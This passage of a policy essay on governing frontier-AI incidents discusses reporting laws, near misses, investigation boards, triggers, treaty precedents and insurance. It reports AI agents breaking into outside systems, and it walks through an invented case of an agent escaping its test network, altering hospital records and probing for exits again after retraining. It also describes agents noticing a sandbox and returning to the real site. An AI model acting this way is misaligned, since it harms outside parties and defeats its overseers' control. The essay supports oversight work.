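People who are more hopeful about warning shots reply that prepared groups can use them. A group that has already drafted a law, found allies and briefed officials can act while a policy window is open, and can explain the incident in the first few days, before a mistaken explanation takes hold. Leicht largely agrees, and recommends both investing in ways to quickly detect AI's role in an attack and building alliances with groups such as trade unions.

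In the worked example, a government that intends to wait anyway would gain 9.7 if preparation raised *s* from 40% to 60%, almost as much as the early precautions cost. This is a good reason to prepare, but not to wait, because the same drafts and briefings would also help to pass a law now.

Some of this work has started. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has proposed a framework for monitoring signs that people are losing control of AI systems and reporting them to policymakers early (IST, *Q&A*, 2026). Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record.

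The reliability of such a record depends on the investigation behind it. The machine learning researcher David Krueger asks whether logs of what a model did are enough to support firm conclusions, and whether anything could have tampered with them. He adds that OpenAI seems to rely heavily on AI in its investigations. Giving outside investigators access to the original records would be one way to address that concern.

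### Have smaller incidents already changed opinion?

Another reply is that a disaster may not be necessary. On this view, the incidents of 2026 have already drawn attention to the problem, and politicians will act once they understand that a severe AI failure could kill them too. Supporters point out that governments took the atomic bomb seriously before anyone had detonated one. However, the United States responded by building it. Leaders who become convinced that AI is extremely powerful may likewise decide to develop it faster.

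In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slowed development. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64% said AI was developing too fast. These results give American politicians little reason to wait for more public support, although people can favour a rule in a poll without voting for the candidate who proposes it.

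It is less clear that the incidents caused this concern. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the summer's disclosures. That question is about everyday life, so it could easily miss a change in how people see extreme risks. But more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing harm (33%), which would be surprising if the break-ins had transformed opinion.

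YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Incidents that everyone heard about should have raised concern at least a little in both groups, so the rise among liberals may owe more to party politics, such as distrust of an administration that opposes slowing AI down. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If concern about AI becomes a party issue, the next incident may persuade fewer people, because many will already have taken a side.

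### When disasters led to treaties

Other countries' AI models can cause harm across borders, so national rules may not be enough. Past disasters suggest that a shock leads to an international agreement when an institution that can bring countries together already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a workable solution is ready.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
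|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Minor so far |
| Aligned interests | Little need to cooperate | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Ready solution | For US regulators | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Agreement | None | Two within five months | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | None yet |

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry set up an institute whose members inspected one another's plants. Other countries studied the accident and changed their training and emergency plans, but they had no reason to negotiate a treaty about American safety rules.

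The explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had agreed on two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Nuclear operators also formed a worldwide association modelled on the American institute from 1979. An early shock can therefore strengthen the response to a later one, contrary to what Leicht suspects.

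Most of the work to protect the ozone layer came before the shock. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN Environment Programme was already holding talks. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and came to support regulation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while scientists were still confirming what had caused the hole, so a clear cause may be helpful but not essential for government action.

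These cases are too few to prove that all five conditions matter, and people remember them because something dramatic happened. Two other cases fit the pattern. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but it did most of its damage within Japan and led only to a non-binding international plan. Covid-19 spread worldwide, but governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines. The resulting treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct enforcement powers, and does not include the United States.

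### How AI does on the five conditions

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Several countries have institutes that test models, and the EU has its AI Office, but none combines technical expertise with the standing to bring rival governments together and draft a treaty. This is a serious weakness because building such an institution usually takes years.

The cause of an incident is sometimes clear. When OpenAI or Anthropic discloses what its own agents did, few people dispute whose model was responsible. The cause is much harder to establish when someone else uses the model. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear whether the attackers had used AI.

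Harm has already crossed borders, as when an American company's agent breached an Australian health portal, but the damage was too small to create the kind of pressure that followed Chernobyl. A larger incident could change this condition overnight, but not the others.

Political interests are probably the biggest obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Governments briefly took the idea seriously after the war, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. An AI agreement that froze an American lead would probably look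 just as unfair to China.

Some problems already have solutions. Companies know how to isolate a test from the internet, and an obligation to warn other countries about dangerous incidents would not require new technology. Emergency powers to shut down AI systems were still proposals in California and Congress in late November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. A limit on the most capable models would be much harder, because AI companies have no substitute for a frontier model, whereas DuPont could sell a substitute for its old chemicals.

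The Chernobyl conventions were modest in a similar way. They required countries to report accidents and offered a way to request help, but did not set standards for reactors. If a serious AI incident leads to a quick treaty, that treaty will probably also be about reporting and assistance. Governments that wait for an incident to bring a strong international limit are therefore hoping for more than countries agreed to in the first months after Chernobyl.

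### What does not carry over from cars, cameras and platforms

The earlier cases are a useful guide to how officials behave, but a less reliable guide to the risks of frontier AI. A robotaxi's crash rate helps predict future crashes because one mile in a city is reasonably similar to the next. AI systems have no such stable rate, because the risk depends on the task, the tools a model can use and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 test sessions therefore can't be used to predict how often its models will misbehave in an office or a laboratory.

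Counting incidents is even less useful for rare disasters. If a million sessions pass without a catastrophe, the true rate is very unlikely to be above three in a million. But at a billion sessions a year, that rate would mean 3,000 catastrophes, so a regulator could not conclude from a million clean sessions that the system was safe enough.

AI models also change faster than most investigations can finish. Robotaxi software changes too, but its job is still driving, while a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of AI's possible contribution to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown between their draft report of March 2025 and the final version that June. NHTSA's second investigation of Autopilot had run for 28 months when Tesla filed a recall. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the model under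 investigation several times. The findings could still help if the newer models shared its training methods or safeguards.

Some AI models are also harder to recall than cars. Tesla could send new software to two million cars, and Waymo can park its whole fleet. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and the developer can't get the copies back or make their owners install a fix. Governments could ask websites to stop hosting the model, and the largest models need expensive hardware that few people own, but these obstacles would only slow its use, not end it. A response after the first serious incident is therefore unlikely to be fully effective for such models, so the more realistic version of the example is the one with a partial response, in which waiting needs an *s* of about 75%.

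Finally, an AI incident may be hard to reproduce. Investigators can send a car back to the intersection where it ran a red light, but an AI agent's behaviour may depend on chance and on a long series of earlier steps. A second run may therefore go differently, which makes it harder to find the cause and test a fix. An AI harm may also be so large that society does not survive to learn from it, whereas Arizona could have used what it learned from Elaine Herzberg's death to protect other pedestrians.

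## What can be decided before the next incident?

Officials in a hurry tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready, so governments would do well to decide five things in advance: what companies must report, who investigates, how narrowly officials can restrict a model, which events trigger a restriction, and when the restriction ends.

### Reporting laws

In 2026 governments often learned weeks late, or from journalists, that AI agents had broken into outside systems. Reporting laws are meant to keep governments from finding out this way. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies that train frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to law firm summaries (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements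 for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026; Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that it occurred | $1 million, then $3 million |
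| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that it occurred | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

All three states also require a company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. A company that spends a month confirming a suspicion could argue in California that it had not yet "discovered" anything. That argument would be much harder to make in New York or Illinois. SB 53 requires every company that has trained a frontier model to report, but its fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

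*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws while companies design their own precautions. There is little public evidence yet on how well this works, because California will not publish its first summary of incident reports before 2027. Federal agencies may also challenge state AI laws, because President Trump has told them to contest those that stand in the way of a light national standard. DWT considers California's and New York's laws possible prime targets.

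### Why the break-ins did not count

By 30 November 2026, none of the agent break-ins had clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta. The three laws use essentially the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
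- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The break-ins caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so they could qualify only as deception. But an agent can break into another company's computers without deceiving its own developer. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and someone has to show that it made a catastrophe more likely.

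California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the break-in a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

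The definition is better suited to a law about disasters than to one meant to warn of them. Under it, an agent could do $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, and its developer might have no duty to report the incident.

Europe has a milder version of the same problem. Under the AI Act, "serious incidents" involve death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU, though Fischer and Presta write that it is unclear whether the company had to.

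None of the state laws reaches far beyond the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about less powerful models.

### Near misses

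The US government now has a definition that would cover most of the break-ins. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

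A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, it is a control incident if an agent gets out of its test network and submits a form on a real government website, but probably a near miss if a filter blocks the agent's attempt to get out.

The guidance is voluntary. GovAI, a think tank, wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models.

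Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than incidents. Suppose a company averages three break-ins a year. If it has six the next year, the risk may have doubled, but six or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. If the company also averages 25 blocked attempts a month, a month with 50 would almost never happen by chance, so the regulator would have a warning within weeks. However, blocked attempts can also rise because the filters have improved, so companies need to report any change in how they detect attempts.

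The aviation industry learned the value of sharing reports of near misses from a crash in 1974. TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

The practical difficulty with AI is the number of reports. Security software may block thousands of harmless actions a day, and an agency with a few dozen staff can't read a report on each. Companies could report serious near misses individually and send monthly totals for the rest. They would still have some say in what counts as serious, so the agency would need to check a sample.

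### Reports as evidence in court

A candid report sets out what failed and when the company knew, and Hoefer points out that plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors could all use it against the company. Companies have reason to fear this. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the beginning of October.

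SB 53 offers limited protection. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them, but the Office of Emergency Services may share them with other agencies and the federal government.

Aviation went further by moving incident reporting away from its regulator. Pilots did not trust a system run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences, so NASA took it over in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the pilot who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received about two million reports.

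That record shows that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient, but it only partly applies to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report about an unreleased model may not hide whose model it was. NASA's system also protects individuals, whereas an AI company that avoids a penalty may have saved money by neglecting its safeguards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats mandatory reports and voluntary channels as separate design choices, and AI could have both.

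GovAI proposes pilot schemes for a "safe harbor", which would give companies some legal protection in return for early, candid reports. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts. If an AI agent altered a hospital's records, the hospital could still demand the logs and sue, but it could not use the company's report as an admission of fault. Companies that report late or leave out important facts should lose the protection.

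### An investigation board

A company that investigates its own failure chooses the questions and decides which answers to publish. GovAI writes that the voluntary investigations of 2026, such as the one into the Hugging Face break-in, were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. It recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

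The usual model is the NTSB, which can demand records and testimony. The agency also lets manufacturers and operators contribute technical expertise under its supervision. It publishes its findings on probable cause and can make urgent recommendations before an investigation is finished. Its reports cannot be used as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

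The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft, recall a car or fine anyone. By its own count, regulators and companies have still adopted about four in five of its recommendations, which is impressive, though the total includes easy changes and some that took years. In 2017 it made a good recommendation on monitoring drivers' attention, but Tesla and its regulator did not act on it, and the Autopilot recall came six years later. An AI board should therefore be paired with a regulator that must respond publicly to each recommendation by a deadline. The regulator could refuse a recommendation, but it would have to give a reason.

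Separating the two jobs means officials sometimes have to act before the investigators finish. But it has a large advantage, because an agency that approved a company's safeguards has a reason to overlook their flaws, while a separate board can criticise both the agency and the company.

The main practical objection is that an AI board might have no evidence to examine, because a company can delete logs or replace the model, whereas a crashed aircraft leaves wreckage. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and using more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of documents that companies publish, not incident logs. A board would also compete for a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies it would investigate.

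Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. Audits can find weak safeguards before anything goes wrong, but they do not replace an investigation of a particular failure.

### Restricting one use before a whole field

Regulators without suitable powers may have to choose between a warning letter and a sweeping ban. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines but gives no official the power to stop a test or withdraw a model. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

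Graded powers would let officials choose among several restrictions:

| Restriction | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One use | No tests with internet access | The fault appears only in that use |
| One model | Customers go back to an older version | The fault appears in many uses of one model |
| One company | No new releases until an outside check | The company hid the fault or keeps failing to fix it |
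| The whole field | A short stop to one kind of test everywhere | Other companies probably have the same fault |

California's freeway order against Waymo is the closest precedent for the first row, but driving on a freeway is easier to define than most uses of AI. A company may also be unable to switch off one ability without weakening others.

Starting with the narrowest restriction can be a mistake if nobody knows what caused the incident. Suppose restricting one company for a week does 20 units of harm, restricting the whole field does 100, and leaving the other companies alone leads to 400 if their models have the same fault. The wider order does 80 more units of harm than the narrow one, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a shared fault is above 20%. If a two-day check could show whether the fault is shared, officials should order the check first, unless waiting two days could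 allow serious harm.

No restriction works well on a model whose weights are already public, which is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before the weights are released. The British committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases as another gap.

Officials could also abuse these powers, for example to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help a competitor. An emergency order should come with written reasons and a right to a quick court appeal, though the order would usually stay in force during the appeal.

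### Triggers agreed in advance

After an incident, companies have strong reasons to argue that it wasn't serious enough to act on, and officials may worry most about headlines. A trigger agreed in advance settles part of that argument by specifying which event or measurement leads to which response.

Many AI companies have written such rules for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from companies including Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. A typical policy names abilities that would pose a severe risk, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place before a model gains those abilities. The policies also commonly include conditions for halting deployment or further development if the safeguards are not ready.

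The company can also change the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. One serious argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may only let less careful ones overtake it. But that argument was available when Anthropic made the promise, and such a promise matters most when competition gets harder, which is also when a company is most likely to withdraw it. The main visible consequence was criticism. According to The Next Web, more than 1,000 people signed a public statement in November that cited the decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

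Anthropic did pause training in late July, but without a binding promise it could choose when to pause and for how long.

State law makes these policies only partly binding. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its published safety framework. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A legislature could require a delay of, say, 90 days before any weaker version takes effect, so that a company that reached a limit could not loosen it that same week.

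Stock exchanges have more experience with automatic triggers. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and markets reopened each time without officials having to improvise. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%, and abandoned it within a week. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt, so the rule may have worsened the falls it was meant to limit.

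AI triggers could backfire in a similar way. If three reported break-ins automatically led to a suspension, a company that had reported two would have a strong reason not to look for a third. Triggers should therefore rely partly on events that outsiders can see, and concealment should bring a harsher response than the incident itself. The response should also start with temporary, limited steps, because nobody can list every dangerous event in advance.

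A trigger can be as simple as a containment plan. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, warns in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends planning, before each system is deployed, what to do with the system during that time.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An emergency rule can outlive the emergency because nobody gains much from repealing it. With an expiry date, the rule ends unless someone makes a case for keeping it.

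The evidence that expiry dates and renewal votes work is mixed. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required a parliamentary vote every six months, and the House of Commons renewed it by 330 votes to 24 and then by 484 to 76. MPs could only accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so those who disliked some of them had little choice but to renew them all.

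Expiry dates seem to work better when new information arrives before the vote. One of the remaining Patriot Act provisions was due to expire in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection as part of a deal to extend the provision. The leak probably mattered more than the date, but the date meant Congress could not ignore the issue.

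Useful rules can also expire by accident. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, but the programme lapsed in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Expiry dates therefore suit emergency restrictions better than permanent duties such as incident reporting, for which a scheduled review is safer.

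A review helps only if it covers the part of the law that may be wrong. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the SB 53 definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This requirement does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the break-ins. New York's regulator has a broader task, because its yearly reports from 2028 must include any recommended updates to the law. Legislators in both states can ignore the recommendations, so a stronger clause would require them to vote on each one.

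### The usage figures that are missing

All five measures need exposure data to work well, and the figures available for AI agents are crude. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Download and user counts are poor measures of exposure because one person may run an agent once and another all day.

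Developers would need to publish at least the following for each major model, every quarter:

- the number of agent sessions and their total running time
- how many were tests, internal work or work for customers
- how many had access to the internet, payments or the power to change outside systems
- how many ran without a person approving important actions
- what share the company monitored, and how many actions its safeguards blocked

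The share of sessions a company monitors is easy to overlook. Suppose two companies each run two million agent sessions. The first reviews all of them and finds 10 break-ins. The second reviews a random tenth and finds four. The second company probably had about 40 break-ins in total, four times as many as the first, even though its lower count makes it look safer.

If companies object that these figures would help competitors, they could publish rounded numbers and give the regulator exact ones. Outsiders would need to audit the figures, since a company could make its rate look better by splitting one long task into many short sessions.

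### Who calls whom in a crisis

A good report is of little use if it goes to the wrong inbox, as OpenAI's warning about the Australian Medicare breach did. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May, distinguishes formal reports to a government from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. The exchange matters more in the first hours, when another company may need to close the same security hole.

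NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Without any new law, each developer and government could name a contact who is available at any hour, and they could rehearse an incident together twice a year. Competitors may also need legal assurance that agreeing to a brief safety pause won't count as illegal collusion.

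Incidents that cross borders need the same arrangements between governments. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for incident reporting on 28 October at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Governments may hesitate to share details of a security flaw that a rival could exploit. They could share a warning and a fix first, then the technical details after everyone has had time to install the fix.

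### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurers can reward precautions without waiting for legislation. If a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, its insurer can expect to pay $1 million a year. A safeguard that halves that chance is worth $500,000 a year in lower premiums.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that markets often build safety records before regulators do. His examples are Lloyd's Register, which assessed ships for insurers, and Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices. But shipwrecks and house fires were common, so insurers had plenty of losses to learn from. Insurers have far fewer losses to learn from for AI agents, and the agents keep changing.

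Insurance also depends on someone being liable. According to Fischer and Presta, companies mostly aren't responsible when their agents hack others, partly because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. A company that doesn't expect to pay for damage has little reason to insure against it, so clearer liability would have to come first.

Even then, insurers could not cover the worst cases. A flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that ruined it too. Nuclear power had a similar problem in 1957. Private insurers would not cover a major accident, so Congress limited the industry's liability. That made reactors insurable but left part of the risk with the public. Insurance is therefore more useful against ordinary break-ins than against catastrophes.

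### One invented incident from start to finish

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on network maintenance. The agent gets out through a badly configured gateway (the software that filters its internet traffic) and changes records in a hospital group's appointment system. The hospitals cancel 300 appointments, but nobody is hurt.

The developer notices two days later. Under SB 53 it would probably have nothing to report. Under a law that used the federal definition, this would count as a control incident, and because hospital records are involved, the developer would call the hospitals and the regulator the same day. It would report that the agent had run 40,000 similar sessions and that the gateway had blocked two earlier attempts to get out. A safe harbor would keep the report itself out of court, but the hospitals could still demand the logs and claim for their losses, which the developer's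 insurer would pay.

If an AI model changes a health system without being instructed to, the law requires the developer to preserve its logs and stop all internet-connected tests for 14 days. Customers can keep using the developer's released models because nothing suggests that those models have the same fault.

On the fourth day, investigators from an independent board learn that a second developer uses the same gateway. The regulator gives that developer 48 hours to check its settings and search its records, rather than freezing the whole field. The developer finds no attempts to get out in 60,000 comparable sessions. At the first developer's rate of three in 40,000, it should have found four or five, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%. The regulator lets it continue.

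The first developer repairs the gateway and retrains the agent. The new version still looks for another way out in six of 200 trial runs on a sealed copy of the network. The regulator therefore extends the restriction for 30 days, with written reasons, and requires 3,000 consecutive runs without such an attempt before lifting it. An agent that still tried once in every 1,000 runs, on average, would have only about a 5% chance of passing.

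Testing on a sealed copy has a weakness, because an agent that recognises the copy might behave well only there. Neely describes an October incident in which agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was testing worked out that they were using a copy of a website and went back to the real one. The board therefore asks for some runs on a network that looks live but cannot reach anything outside, and it checks the logs for signs that the agent noticed the network was not live.

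The agent passes on day 38, and the regulator lifts the restriction six days before it would have expired. In its final report two months later, the board finds that nobody at the company had looked at the two blocked attempts. It recommends that a person review every such attempt within a day. The regulator adopts the recommendation for all developers as a one-year rule. Before the year ends, the regulator compares escapes per 100,000 sessions before and after the change, along with the hours staff spent on reviews. It must justify the rule again or let it lapse.
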